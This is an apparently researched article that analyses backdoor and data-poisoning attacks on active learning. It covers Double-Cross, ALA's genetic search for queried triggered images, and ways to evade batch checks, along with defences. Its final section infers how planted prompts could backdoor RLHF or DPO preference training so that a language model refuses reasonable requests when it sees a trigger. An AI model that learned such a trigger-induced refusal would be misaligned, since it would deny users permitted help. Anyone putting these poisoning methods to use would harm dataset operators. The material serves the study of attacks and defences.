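The built-in method is a harder target for Double-Cross than the own-model template. Its threshold changes from round to round, so an attacker cannot look it up beforehand. It does not work on streaming jobs, so planted items have to be in the dataset when the job starts. By default, the model that chooses the items doesn't exist until then, so an outsider cannot probe it in advance. A customer can start a job with a model from an earlier one, but the attacker would still need a way to send it images. In the own-model workflow, by contrast, the model that chooses the items may be one that the public can already query.

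Ground Truth keeps going until it has labelled the whole dataset or reaches another limit, such as the customer's budget for human labels. A planted item that people never see can still end up in the finished dataset with a label from the model.

### Labels that no person checks

The 2020 template also kept the items it did not send to people, labelled them with the current model's predictions, and included them in the next round of training. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that this could allow a different attack, in which the trigger makes the model confident in the attacker's label. They did not test this attack, because most active learning systems do not train on their own predictions.

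One way an attacker could use automatic labelling is to add a trigger to photographs of frogs that the model already recognises. The labels would be correct, as in Double-Cross, but no annotator would look at the images, so the trigger could be as conspicuous as a bright square. The model would learn little from images it already classifies confidently, though an attacker could reduce this problem by aiming for confidence just above the threshold for automatic labelling. The problem mostly disappears if the customer trains a new model on the finished dataset, because that model starts with low confidence on every image.

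The other way is to alter photographs of trucks until the model confidently labels them as frogs. A person would correct the label, but the service never shows these images to one, so false labels enter the dataset even if every annotator is honest and careful. This requires noise fitted closely to the labelling model, as in an evasion attack. An evasion attack ordinarily stops working when the operator replaces the model, but these false labels stay in the dataset and can cause errors in every model trained on it.

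Ground Truth's 95% requirement would probably not prevent either attack, because it applies to average accuracy. In a dataset of 10,000 images that includes 20 altered trucks, the service would use about 1,000 images for validation, and about two of those would be altered trucks. If the model is confident about 500 of the validation images, including both trucks, the two errors lower its measured accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, and the requirement allows 25 errors. The triggered frogs would not count as errors.

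A model's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether its labels are correct, even without an attacker. Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues note in *Pearls from Pebbles* (2024) that many models are overconfident, which makes automatic labelling based on a confidence threshold perform poorly. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (2022) examines whether users can trust the datasets such systems produce. Rechecking the automatic labels by hand would expose the altered trucks but not the triggered frogs.

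## Two 2025 studies of backdoors that depend on being queried

In April 2025, Mendez (2025), in a Delft master's thesis titled *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, compared triggers added before the learner chose its queries with triggers added afterwards. In August, Zhi and colleagues published ALA, which, unlike Double-Cross, separates the trigger from the changes that get an image queried. Together, the studies give some idea of how much less effective a backdoor attack is when the learner must first select the poisoned images.

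### Tuning an image around a ready-made trigger

ALA's attacker has a copy of the deployed model, parameters included, and can alter some of the newly arriving items before they enter the pool. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker ranks the new items by entropy and looks through them from the top, keeping those that belong to the target class.
2. For each one, the attacker makes 100 altered copies by adding noise, blurring the image or changing its brightness and contrast.
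3. The attacker adds the trigger to every copy and measures the entropy of the model's prediction.
4. The copy with the highest entropy, minus its trigger, becomes the starting point for the next 100 copies. After up to 15 such generations, the attacker plants the best version with its trigger on.

This kind of trial and selection is called a genetic algorithm. Adding the trigger last keeps the blurring from smearing it.

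The first step takes some human work. The CIFAR-10 pool was built from the dataset's 10,000 test photographs, so the attacker has to find 50 images of the target class to plant 0.5%. If all ten classes are equally common among the uncertain images, that means looking at about 500, half as many as the learner will pay annotators to label.

The search itself needs 1,500 model evaluations per image, or 75,000 for 50 images. It uses only the class probabilities, though Zhi and colleagues also give their attacker the parameters. Someone who could send images to the victim and see its probabilities could presumably run the same search, with about a seventh of the probes used to train a Double-Cross generator. The ALA experiments did not test this.

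Zhi and colleagues used two triggers. One is a wave, a regular pattern of light and dark bands across the whole image. The other is a small patch, combined with noise that makes the object harder for a model to recognise. They describe both as imperceptible but did not show them to annotators. The wave has an amplitude of 50, so it can brighten or darken a pixel by about a fifth of the usual 0 to 255 scale, and people may well see it.

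To imitate unfamiliar new data, the researchers corrupted each test photograph in one of 19 ways, trying again until the model misclassified it. This pool would have helped to hide the faint stripes, because annotators who look at damaged photographs all day are less likely to remark on them.

### How a trigger can keep an image from being queried

The attacker starts with images near the decision boundary. Few images lie there, so almost any change to one of them, including adding a trigger, will probably move it away. The noise that comes with the patch is a particular problem because it pushes the image away from its correct class. If the noise pushes the image far enough, the model becomes confident in a wrong answer and the entropy drops.

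This happened on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. When the attacker added the patch but skipped the genetic search, a learner using entropy queried none of the planted images in the first round and 2% of them over the whole run, compared with 12.8% for random selection. The planted images had been among the most uncertain of their class, but the trigger moved them almost to the end of the query order.

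The wave did less damage on CIFAR-10. The search still helped a great deal, but even without it the entropy learner queried 29.1% of the images that carried the wave, about four times as many as random choice did.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the results for the wave when 0.5% of the pool is planted and 10% is labelled over ten rounds. The selection rates are totals for the whole run.

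| Acquisition function | Selection rate, no search | Selection rate, 15 generations | Attack success, no search | Attack success, 15 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.6% | 8.6% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 48.2% |

Five generations raised the selection rate under entropy to 75.9% and the attack success rate to 43.6%. The next ten generations barely increased the attack success rate.

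Margin sampling resisted the attack best because the search was tuned for entropy, but ALA can tune images for any uncertainty score. The 35.5% comes from an attack tuned for a different acquisition function, so it does not show that margin sampling is safer against an attack tuned for margin.

These success rates are averages over ten target classes, and they vary widely by class. With 1% of the pool planted, the wave succeeded more than half the time for most classes and over 70% of the time for some. An attacker who doesn't mind which class the model predicts could pick an easy one.

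The backdoor barely changed the model's accuracy on clean new images, which was 55.2% for the entropy learner under attack and 55.0% in a control run without planted images. Random selection reached 57.8%, so in this experiment selecting by entropy exposed the operator to a much stronger attack without producing a better classifier. On Fashion-MNIST, entropy beat random selection by about two percentage points.

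### Almost everything happens in the first round

The entropy learner queried 89.4% of the tuned images in its first round and almost none of the remaining tuned images in the next nine. Random selection would have queried about 9% of them. They had presumably ranked not far below the first round's cutoff, so one might have expected the learner to query them next.

Zhi and colleagues attribute this to retraining, which moves the decision boundary away from images tuned for the old model. The backdoor itself probably also contributes, because after one round the trigger was already making the model more confident in its predictions. At that point, the model assigned 41.2% of triggered test images to the target class, compared with 43.7% at the end.

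The attack is also conspicuous because the planted images are concentrated in one round. Each batch holds 100 images, or 1% of the pool. The first batch contained about 45 of the 50 planted images (89.4%), so they made up about 45% of the batch but only 0.5% of the pool, an 89-fold enrichment. Those 45 images are only 4.5% of the full labelling budget of 1,000 images.

All 45 planted images belong to the target class. With five or six honest images of that class, they would fill half of the first batch, where an operator would expect about a tenth. Uncertainty sampling often favours some classes, so a modest excess would mean little, but half a batch should draw attention. The class would make up only about 14% of the final labelled set, which is much easier to miss, so an operator has to check each batch separately. If 1% of the pool were planted, the attack would be even easier to notice,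 because about 73 of the first 100 images would be planted.

An attacker could spread the images out by planting five before each round. This would require a copy of the current model each time, which ALA's assumptions allow but few outsiders would have. The attacker would also have to tune later images against a model that has begun to learn the trigger.

### Where the 94% comes from

The abstract of the ALA paper reports attack success rates of up to 94%, about twice the figures in the table above. The 94% results come from SVHN, the house-number dataset, with the wave as the trigger and 1% of the pool planted. The rate was 94.0% with entropy and 94.1% with least confidence.

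Random choice gave 84.4% in the same setting. If the pool was the full SVHN test set of 26,032 images, the attacker planted about 260, and random choice sent about 29 of them to the annotator. The network would already have learned the trigger well from those 29, so the attacker had little to gain from getting more of them queried. The 94% therefore mostly reflects how easy the wave is to learn from pictures of digits. The gain over random choice was about 10 percentage points, compared with 27 on CIFAR-10 at 0.5%.

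The SVHN results with 0.5% planted are less reliable, though they look more impressive, at 93.0% for entropy and 64.6% for random choice. Tuning images should make no difference to a learner that chooses at random, yet its attack success rate ranged from 51% to 74% across the four search lengths. The appendix also lists identical selection rates for the wave and the patch in this setting, so at least one of the two sets must be wrong.

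### What happens when the learner has no choice

Zhi and colleagues also ran a control in which they put all the planted images into training in the first round, regardless of what the acquisition function would have chosen. On CIFAR-10, with 0.5% planted and the wave as the trigger, the attack succeeded 46.0% of the time.

The difference between this figure and those in the earlier table measures how much an attacker loses by depending on the learner to select the planted images. The loss is about 30 percentage points under random choice. Starting from uncertain images reduces it to 16 points against an entropy learner, and the genetic search reduces it to 2. The paper calls 46.0% an estimated upper bound, but the least-confidence learner exceeded it with 48.2%. This may be because the control apparently used a single set of images for every search length, while the tuned images were harder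 for the model and may have taught it slightly more.

With the patch, the control gives a different picture. The table compares the two triggers, using 15 generations of search for the entropy columns.

| Dataset and share planted | Wave, all labelled in round 1 | Wave, chosen by entropy | Patch, all labelled in round 1 | Patch, chosen by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 46.0% | 43.7% | 55.1% | 25.0% |
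| CIFAR-10, 1% | 60.3% | 48.1% | 66.6% | 33.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.5% | 33.3% | 29.0% | 35.8% | 20.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1% | 31.5% | 34.2% | 47.6% | 22.4% |
| SVHN, 0.5% | 91.6% | 93.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| SVHN, 1% | 94.3% | 94.0% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

On SVHN, the patch never exceeds the 10% expected from guessing. On the other two datasets, it beats the wave when every planted image is labelled but loses to it when the learner chooses which images to label. Testing both triggers by adding them directly to the labelled set would therefore have led to the wrong choice in all four cases.

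A low selection rate is only a small part of the reason. With 1% planted on CIFAR-10, the entropy learner queried 74% of the images with either trigger. For the patch, about 74 tuned images achieved 33.8%, while 50 images in the 0.5% control achieved 55.1%, so each tuned image must have been less effective at implanting the backdoor.

The search probably caused this. The noise around the patch is meant to make the object hard to recognise, so that the model relies on the patch as evidence for the label. A search for high entropy favours copies in which the noise has not made the model confidently wrong, and the noise may work least well in those copies. The wave doesn't use such noise, so the search can't weaken it in this way. An attacker choosing a trigger would have to test it together with the tuning.

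### Tuned images do not work on other models

All these results depend on the attacker having the victim's own model. Images tuned on one network lost their advantage when placed in another network's pool, and the attack success rate fell to about its level under random selection. Zhi and colleagues tried three standard ways of making attacks carry over between models (tuning on several models at once, using gradients, and varying the input during tuning), but none helped. The paper states this but gives no figures.

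Two networks can classify nearly every ordinary photograph the same way but differ on which ones are borderline. An image's entropy is high only if the image is close to the network's decision boundary, and that boundary is in a slightly different place for each network. The genetic search makes the problem worse because it picks the best of 100 copies, up to 15 times, according to a single model. Much of what it finds will therefore be specific to that model.

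Double-Cross does not contradict this, because its attacker probes the victim directly, so the attack does not need to transfer. Both attacks, like the colliding images of Müller and Böttinger, depend on access to all or part of the model that decides what the learner queries.

Only the advantage in selection fails to transfer. The wave is a fixed pattern that doesn't depend on any model, so it should still create a backdoor in any network that trains on enough images containing it. An attacker without access to the model can compensate by planting more images. If the learner queries 10% of its pool, this attacker would have to plant about 450 images to get 45 labelled, or 4.5% of a pool of 10,000. An attacker with access needs 50. On data like SVHN, where a few dozen labelled images were enough, access to the model helps much less.

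### Earlier attacks on the acquisition function

The ALA paper wrongly describes its attack as the first to use the acquisition function against an active learner. Zhao, Long and colleagues attacked the selection step in 2012, and Miller and colleagues did so in 2017. In a 2019 survey, Miller and colleagues observed that querying the most uncertain item "plays right into the adversary's hands". Double-Cross, a clean-label backdoor attack on active learning, followed in 2021. The ALA paper cites none of this work.

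ALA keeps its trigger and its tuning separate, so it shows how much each contributes. Its control run also gives an estimate of how much the attack loses through selection, which Double-Cross does not provide.

### Adding triggers before or after the query

Mendez studied the same disadvantage using triggered images that nobody had designed to be queried. She trained pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. For one network in each pair, the attacker added a trigger to a random 1% or 5% of the pool before learning began. For the other, the attacker added the trigger to 1% or 5% of a batch after the learner had chosen that batch. The second attacker would need to handle the data between selection and training, as a labelling contractor might.

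Both learners queried 1,500 images in each of 15 rounds, picking those with the lowest prediction confidence. On CIFAR-10 that is 22,500 images from a pool of 47,400. If the trigger had no influence on selection, the first attacker would get about 225 of 474 triggered images into training at the 1% rate. The second would also get 225, so neither attacker starts with an advantage.

The experiment used two triggers, a faint noise pattern based on LIRA and a slight warping of the image called WaNet. The table shows the attack success rates after the last round, averaged over five runs.

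| Dataset and trigger | Before the query, 1% | After the query, 1% | Before the query, 5% | After the query, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise | 86.8% | 99.7% | 62.2% | 100.0% |
| MNIST, warping | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| GTSRB, noise | 53.7% | 75.4% | 85.6% | 87.2% |
| GTSRB, warping | 62.8% | 86.5% | 89.6% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 81.5% | 87.7% | 79.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, warping | 51.0% | 89.3% | 75.1% | 98.2% |

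Waiting until after the query worked better in all 12 comparisons, by 16 percentage points on average. The gap ranged from almost nothing to 38 points.

Mendez explains that an attacker who acts first cannot be sure the learner will query the triggered images. This explains the gap only if the learner queried fewer triggered images than it would have by chance, since chance alone would have given both attackers the same number. It plausibly did, because once the model has seen some triggered images, it becomes confident about the rest and stops querying them, much as the ALA learner ignored its leftover items.

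*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) provides further support from a study of how to pick a small training set from data that already has labels. Zhao and Wressnegger added a trigger to 5% of the images in CIFAR-10 and used entropy, margin and least confidence to select one subset each. Triggered images made up less than 5% of the subsets because the network quickly learned to classify them with high confidence. The effect was unstable and weakened late in training, when the network also classified most clean images with high confidence.

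The thesis reports no selection rates for this experiment, so the explanation remains open. There are also reasons to be cautious about some of its other figures. Planting before the query lowered accuracy on clean GTSRB images by as much as 32 percentage points. Mendez describes the loss of clean accuracy as low overall, but an operator would notice a drop this large. The drop is also hard to explain, because 5% of that pool is only about 1,550 images, out of 22,500 that received labels. The two networks in a pair may have differed in more than the timing of the attack. With the noise trigger on MNIST, planting five times as many images made the attack less successful.

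The triggered images apparently also carried false labels, as in most of the thesis's other experiments. An outsider who can only add items to a pool could not assign those labels. Selection also had little chance to filter images out, because the learner eventually queried 47% of the CIFAR-10 pool and 73% of the GTSRB pool. ALA's control is a better guide to a clean-label attack on a learner with a small budget. In that control, the attacker lost about 30 points when its images were queried no more often than chance.

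### Which images carry a trigger best

In another of the thesis's experiments, the attacker again acted after the query, but chose which images in the batch would get the trigger and a false label. Choosing the most uncertain images gave the lowest attack success rate in 37 of 54 comparisons with choosing the most confident images and choosing at random. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 5% of each 1,500-image batch poisoned, the attack succeeded 7% of the time with the most uncertain images and 81% with the most confident.

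Whether this counts against attacks like ALA, whose images must be uncertain to be queried, depends on the labels. Suppose an attacker puts a trigger on a clear photograph of a truck and labels it "frog". The network can hardly fit that label without using the trigger. If the photograph is so unclear that it might show a frog, the network can fit the label by moving its decision boundary a little, and it learns less about the trigger.

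The argument reverses when the labels are correct, because the network learns most from images that are hard for it to classify, as with Double-Cross. The thesis's finding about uncertain images therefore probably does not apply to clean-label attacks.

Mendez did test clean labels, again adding the trigger after the query. The attacker could add it only to images of the target class, and the learner's queries determined how many were available. With 43 classes, a batch of 1,500 traffic signs contains about 35 of each on average, while a 5% poisoning rate requires 75. On GTSRB, the warping trigger reached 43.7% with clean labels in the small network, compared with 96.6% for a similar warp in the before-and-after experiment.

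An outsider who plants images before the query can include as many frogs or stop signs as they like. For clean-label attacks, this advantage partly makes up for the risk that the learner won't select the planted images.

### Acquisition functions that look for variety

Neither study attacked a learner that selects for diversity. Zhi and colleagues expect that such an attack would need different tuning, based on distances between items in feature space or on how the items cluster.

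A finding by Zhao and Wressnegger suggests that it could work. One of the selection methods they considered was k-Center Greedy, the usual way to do Coreset selection, which aims to cover the whole dataset. They found that this coverage makes the subset more likely to include triggered images. If images with the same trigger form a region of their own, a method that selects from every region will select some of them, even if the model is already confident about them and uncertainty sampling would therefore tend to skip them.

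Coreset may query a tight cluster, but it is unlikely to select more than one item from it, and a backdoor needs more than one. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 30% with about 18 labelled images containing the wave, and 44% with about 45.

The attacker would therefore want images that share a trigger but otherwise lie far apart in feature space, such as frogs photographed in very different surroundings. This is difficult because a strong pattern common to all the images tends to draw their features together. BADGE would be even harder to attack because it also selects for uncertainty, so the attacker would have to keep every image near the decision boundary while spreading them out.

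## Defences that screen or change what gets queried

Screening the pool for anomalies is the obvious way to keep planted images out of training, but Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that it may also remove useful items, because an active learner looks for unusual items and has the most to learn from them. *Defending active learning against adversarial inputs in automated document classification* (Pi, Lu and colleagues, 2016) addressed the defence of text classifiers five years before Double-Cross, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues cite it among work that looks for anomalies.

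### Unusual in content, in noise or in source

How serious the conflict is depends on what the filter treats as unusual.

A filter that removes unusual content would be the worst kind to use. It would remove the first examples of a new kind of malware, or of an animal missing from the training data, which are the items the operator most wants labelled. It would also keep the images planted in Double-Cross and ALA, because they show ordinary Rottweilers and frogs.

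A filter for unusual noise would keep a sharp photograph of a new animal and might catch the Double-Cross pattern. If most honest images are clean, the filter would discard few of them. But in ALA's experiments every photograph in the pool was corrupted, so a noise filter would have removed many of the photographs the learner needed. A filter tuned to fine grain would probably also miss ALA's wave, whose bands repeat only about every five pixels.

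An operator can use the source of an item to decide where to look, but cannot identify an attack from the source alone. A large group of unusual images from one new account may come from an attacker, or from a hospital that has just bought a different scanner.

An operator can also check what the queried images have in common. Fifty frog images with exactly the same grain are hard to explain innocently, even though one grainy image means little. A simple test is to average all the images in a batch that received the same label. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 63 on the 0 to 255 scale, and averaging 50 photographs reduces this variation to about 9. ALA's wave has an amplitude of 50, and about 45 of the 50 target-class images in the first batch carried it, so the wave would have an amplitude of about 45 in the average and stand out clearly. This check comes after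 the annotator has labelled the batch but before the learner trains on it. It therefore wastes some labels, but it doesn't discard legitimate images for being unusual.

An attacker who expected this check could shift the wave by a different amount in each image, so the bands cancel out in the average. The model would then have to learn to recognise the bands in any position, which might take more planted images. Nobody seems to have tested either the check or this way of evading it.

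### A defence tested mainly against a dishonest annotator

Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, changed the learner's loop in four ways:

1. The learner groups the pool into clusters and queries the items in each cluster that are farthest from everything already labelled.
2. It makes artificial training examples from the labelled images. It adds random noise to some copies, and for others it searches for a very small change that makes the current model give the wrong answer. These copies lie just across the decision boundary and keep the original label, so they add training data where the model is weakest without using up the labelling budget.
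3. After each round, it measures accuracy on a labelled test set that the operator keeps secret.
4. If accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount, three other annotators relabel the newest items. The learner discards any item on which the three disagree. If they agree with each other but not with the original annotator, it trusts that annotator less.

The experiment used only the airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, with 3,000 training images and 2,000 test images. Ten simulated annotators made mistakes 5% of the time, and an eleventh deliberately labelled airplanes "frog". A learner that chose its queries at random, without any of the four changes, stayed between 44% and 52% accuracy even after using all 3,000 images. The new method needed about a third of the images to reach 89%, the same accuracy as a model trained on the full set without the malicious annotator.

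The attacker in this test is a corrupt annotator who falsifies labels on items the learner has already chosen. The annotator plants nothing, so the gap between 50% and 89% is not evidence about planted items.

The 50% figure is also surprisingly low. If the eleven annotators shared the work equally, about 14% of the airplanes would have been labelled as frogs, and a classifier should still be able to learn the difference from the other 86%. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that consistent mislabelling does more damage than random mistakes, but a fall to the level of guessing is a very large effect, so the baseline may have had some other problem. It is also unclear from the comparison which of the four changes helped, though relabelling is the most likely. But relabelling also removes legitimate images. If each annotator is wrong 5% of the time, three annotators would disagree on about one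 legitimate image in seven, and the learner would discard it.

A second test did put planted images in the pool, using feature collisions of the older kind, each aimed at a particular test image. Lin and colleagues kept 67 planted images that had misled the baseline model. Under this attack, the new method was about as accurate as random choice and needed half as many labels. But the attack, as the paper explains, does not change the answers for any other images, so overall accuracy cannot show whether the defence stopped it. The paper does not report how many planted images the learner queried or how often the model still misclassified the targeted images.

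A Double-Cross attack would get past the last two steps unchanged. A backdoor does not lower accuracy on the secret test set, so nothing would prompt the relabelling. Even if relabelling took place, three additional honest annotators would give the planted images the same labels. The artificial examples are more promising, since they resemble the robust training that weakened Double-Cross. Selecting for variety might also help, unless the attacker's photographs are varied too.

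Theoretical work also emphasizes labels. *Corruption Robust Active Learning* studies a stream learner that keeps every classifier that fits the labels so far well enough, and queries an item only when those classifiers disagree about it. False labels can make such a learner discard the best classifier. The study shows that a slightly more lenient rule for discarding classifiers preserves nearly all the savings in labels under mild corruption. This rule can fail under more general corruption, so the study offers a different algorithm for that case.

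### Keeping queries within the known classes

Open-set active learning deals with pools that contain items from unwanted classes. Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning for Open-set Annotation*, give the example of a photo-sharing site that wants to train a classifier for sports pictures but whose pool also contains pictures of cats and pianos. Uncertainty sampling tends to query these pictures because the classifier's predictions for them are uncertain, and each such query wastes a label.

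LfOSA trains a second network to recognise items from unknown classes, using the items that annotators reject as training data. The learner then queries the items that this network rates most likely to belong to a known class. On CIFAR-10, with two of the ten classes known, LfOSA found a share of the pool's known-class items that was on average 69 percentage points higher than the share found by random selection.

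Annotators in open-set active learning can say that an item belongs to none of the known classes, which the oracle in the 2017 digit experiment could not do. They put such items in a separate class in *Entropic Open-set Active Learning* (2023) and mark them invalid in *Inconsistency-Based Data-Centric Active Open-Set Annotation* (2024).

Open-set methods should therefore work well against planted items that show something irrelevant or nothing recognisable. The first few would still use up some of the labelling budget, but the detector should then recognise others of the same kind. These methods offer little protection against a frog image with a trigger added, because it belongs to a known class.

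LfOSA might even make a backdoor easier to plant. It queries the most typical items, so images tuned for uncertainty would rank low. But an attacker who knew this could skip the tuning and put the trigger on clear photographs of frogs, as long as the trigger didn't lower the detector's confidence. A model learns less from easy images, but Ning and colleagues trained theirs for 100 passes in every round, which gives it many chances to pick up a pattern.

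Later methods look for items that are informative as well as likely to be in a known class, among them Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Uncertainty-Based Active Learning for Open-Set Annotation*. A more recent one, by Zong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Unknowns*, works in two steps. It first keeps the items for which the evidence for the best known class most exceeds the evidence for the best unknown class. It then ranks these by

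JS(p, u) × JS(p, c),

where p is the model's prediction, u gives every known class the same probability, and c gives the leading class a probability of 1. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The product is therefore zero both for a completely confident prediction and for a completely undecided one. For ten known classes, it works out as follows.

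| Prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| One class at 100% | 0 |
| One class at 90%, the rest spread evenly | 0.013 |
| Two classes at 50% each | 0.091 |
| Three classes at 33% each | 0.109 |
| All ten classes at 10% each | 0 |

Entropy would rank the last row first. Müller and Böttinger's colliding images start out with almost exactly that prediction, so the rule from Zong, Chi and colleagues would rank them near the bottom, although it was not designed as a defence. An attacker who knew of the rule could choose a different collision point, such as the midpoint between the average features of frogs and trucks. The classifier would probably give those two classes similar probabilities there, and planting equal numbers of frogs and trucks would keep them similar. Grey-box Double-Cross images need no such change, because their generator is designed to make the top two classes equally probable, which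 gives a score close to the highest in the table.

Open-set methods also resolve the conflict between screening and novelty by not trying to learn new classes. This is fine for a site that only wants to recognise sports, but for a malware filter, the unknown class may be the new threat the operator is looking for.

### Combining acquisition functions

Zhi and colleagues suggested several defences against ALA in 2025 but tested none of them. No evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure a defence against backdoor images designed to be queried. Results from ordinary backdoor defences are a poor substitute. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on such defences, ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the experimental setup. It also found that papers report too little about how defences behave when there is no attack. This omission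 is serious for active learning, because a filter's main drawback may be that it removes legitimate data.

One suggested defence is to randomise or combine several acquisition functions, which extends the mixed selection rule that Miller and colleagues tested in 2017. The protection depends heavily on which functions are used. When Zhi and colleagues tuned Fashion-MNIST images with the patch trigger for entropy, the entropy learner queried 62% of them and the least-confidence learner 68%, compared with 13% for margin and 10% for random choice. Adding margin to entropy would therefore give some protection, but adding least confidence would give none.

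An attacker who knew that the learner combined all three uncertainty scores could tune images towards equal probabilities for every class, which all three rank highest. It would be harder to make images that score highly on both entropy and the 2026 open-set score, because the prediction with the highest entropy gets an open-set score of zero. The attacker could prepare a separate set of images for each rule, or settle for images that do moderately well on both. Either approach would probably require more planted images for the same effect, so combining two rules that score undecided predictions differently looks like a better defence than combining the three uncertainty scores.

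Zhi and colleagues also mention entropy regularisation, which penalises overconfident predictions during training. If the learner selects from a pool, this could make more honest items compete with the planted ones for queries. If it selects from a stream using a fixed threshold, this could let more planted items through, because the model is less confident.

### Limits on contributors and checks on each batch

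An operator who knows where items come from can limit how many of each contributor's items go to annotators in a round. In ALA's first round on CIFAR-10, about 45 of the 100 queried images were planted. With a limit of two per contributor, the attacker would need 23 accounts to get the same number labelled. Needing that many accounts is a real obstacle if each requires a payment or proof of identity, but only a small one if each requires just an email address. Limiting submissions instead would be much less useful, because the attacker's 50 images were only 0.5% of the pool.

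The operator can also look for contributors whose items the learner queries unusually often. Suppose the learner queries 1% of the pool in each round, and the operator investigates any account with a rate above 5%. To stay under that threshold, an attacker would need to pad their accounts with ordinary images that the learner is unlikely to query. Getting 45 planted images labelled would then take about 900 submissions instead of 50. The hospital with the new scanner might exceed the threshold too, so the operator should inspect such accounts before excluding them. Neither check works against an attacker with hundreds of accounts that submit one image each, or on data scraped from the web with no reliable record of who made it.

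A defender can check the class balance of each batch without knowing where the images came from. With ten equally common classes, any given class makes up 20 or more of 100 images in only about one in 500 batches without planted images. An alarm set at 20 images per class would easily have caught ALA's first batch.

An attacker who knew about the alarm could spread the planted images out so that five were queried in each of ten rounds. The target class would then average 14 or 15 images per batch, and the chance of at least one alarm over the ten rounds would be about 40%. However, over ten rounds with no planted images, the chance of a false alarm for at least one class is about 18%, and it would be higher in practice because uncertainty sampling favours some classes. An alarm would therefore be weak evidence of such an attack. The main benefit of the alarm is that it forces the attacker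 to spread the images out, which requires a copy of the current model in every round.

### Asking annotators about more than the label

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues considered training annotators to spot triggers but thought it would be hard to describe what to look for, because an attacker can change the pattern.

Annotators may not need a description of what to look for. An operator could ask them whether an image looks altered, or show them all the images in a batch that received the same label on one screen and ask whether they share anything odd. The second question works better against this attack, because the attacker can make each image look acceptable but still has to repeat the trigger. It also adds little work, since one person can look over a screen of 50 images much faster than they can label them. In a pool of damaged photographs like ALA's, annotators asked about one image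 at a time would report many images the attacker never touched, but they might still notice a repeated pattern.

An attacker who expected these questions could use a fainter trigger and plant it over more rounds, as Double-Cross did with toy terriers. The attacker could also use a visible trigger with an innocent explanation, such as a pair of glasses. Annotators would then have no reason to call any single photograph altered, and they may not find a screen full of people wearing glasses odd unless they also see how rare glasses are in the rest of the pool.

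## Preference collection: what an outsider can place among the candidates

Developers of language models also pay people to label data, usually by choosing between two responses to the same prompt. The model learns from these labels which kind of response people prefer. Some training methods use an acquisition function to select which comparisons to send to the oracle, and outsiders may be able to add prompts to the pool. No one appears to have published an experiment that plants prompts or responses to steer this selection, so the claim that it would work is inferred from the results on images.

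### How a comparison trains a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, a network that gives each response a score. If responses A and B have scores a and b, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the annotators' choices. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that score highly.

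Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It calculates the reward of response y to prompt x from the language model itself:

r(x, y) = β ln [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)],

where p is the probability the model now gives the response, p₀ is the probability it gave before this training began, and β is a constant. A response has a high reward if training has made it much more likely.

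Both methods use only the difference between the two responses' rewards, which makes a backdoor harder to plant through prompts. A phrase in the prompt that raises both rewards equally does not change that difference. A trigger on a photograph of a frog can raise the "frog" score by itself, but a trigger in a prompt has to favour one kind of response over another. An attacker might achieve this, even when annotators label honestly, by putting the trigger only in prompts where refusing is the better response. The model might then learn to refuse reasonable requests that contain the trigger.

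### Whether choosing comparisons pays

Developers select comparisons to save money, especially in fields where annotators need expertise. *ActiveUltraFeedback* by Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) matched or beat earlier ways of building preference datasets with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) also reports high performance with far fewer queries.

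Other results are less favourable. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random choice on four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection gave no consistent advantage, and each cycle of querying and training took about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was to keep one small model from losing general ability during training. The study tested only one selection method and no very large models. A developer persuaded by this result would choose comparisons at random, leaving an attacker no acquisition function to exploit.

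### Three ways to choose a comparison

Two of the rules come from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's experiment on summarising Reddit posts, the learner drew 2,048 posts at random in each round and wrote two summaries of each. It scored the pairs, sent the 128 highest-scoring pairs to the oracle and retrained.

The first rule uses the entropy of the model's answers to a prompt. The learner estimates this by sampling eight responses and averaging −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave each one. The score is high when the answers are hard to predict. It doesn't depend on how good the responses are, so the rule favors neither near ties nor large gaps. The score also sums the uncertainty of every token (a word or part of a word), so prompts that lead to long answers tend to score higher. At 0.5 nats per token,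 a 100-token answer contributes 50 nats and a 300-token answer contributes 150.

The second rule queries the pairs with the largest predicted gap between the two rewards, the reverse of margin sampling, which queries near ties. Muldrew and colleagues wanted to find pairs on which the model was confidently wrong. In DPO, the push from a labelled pair is proportional to the probability the model had given to the losing response. With a gap of 3, that probability is 0.95 if the oracle disagrees with the model and 0.05 if it agrees. With a near tie, it is about 0.5 either way. A pair with a large gap therefore gives a larger push on average than a near tie only if the model's prediction is wrong more than half the time.

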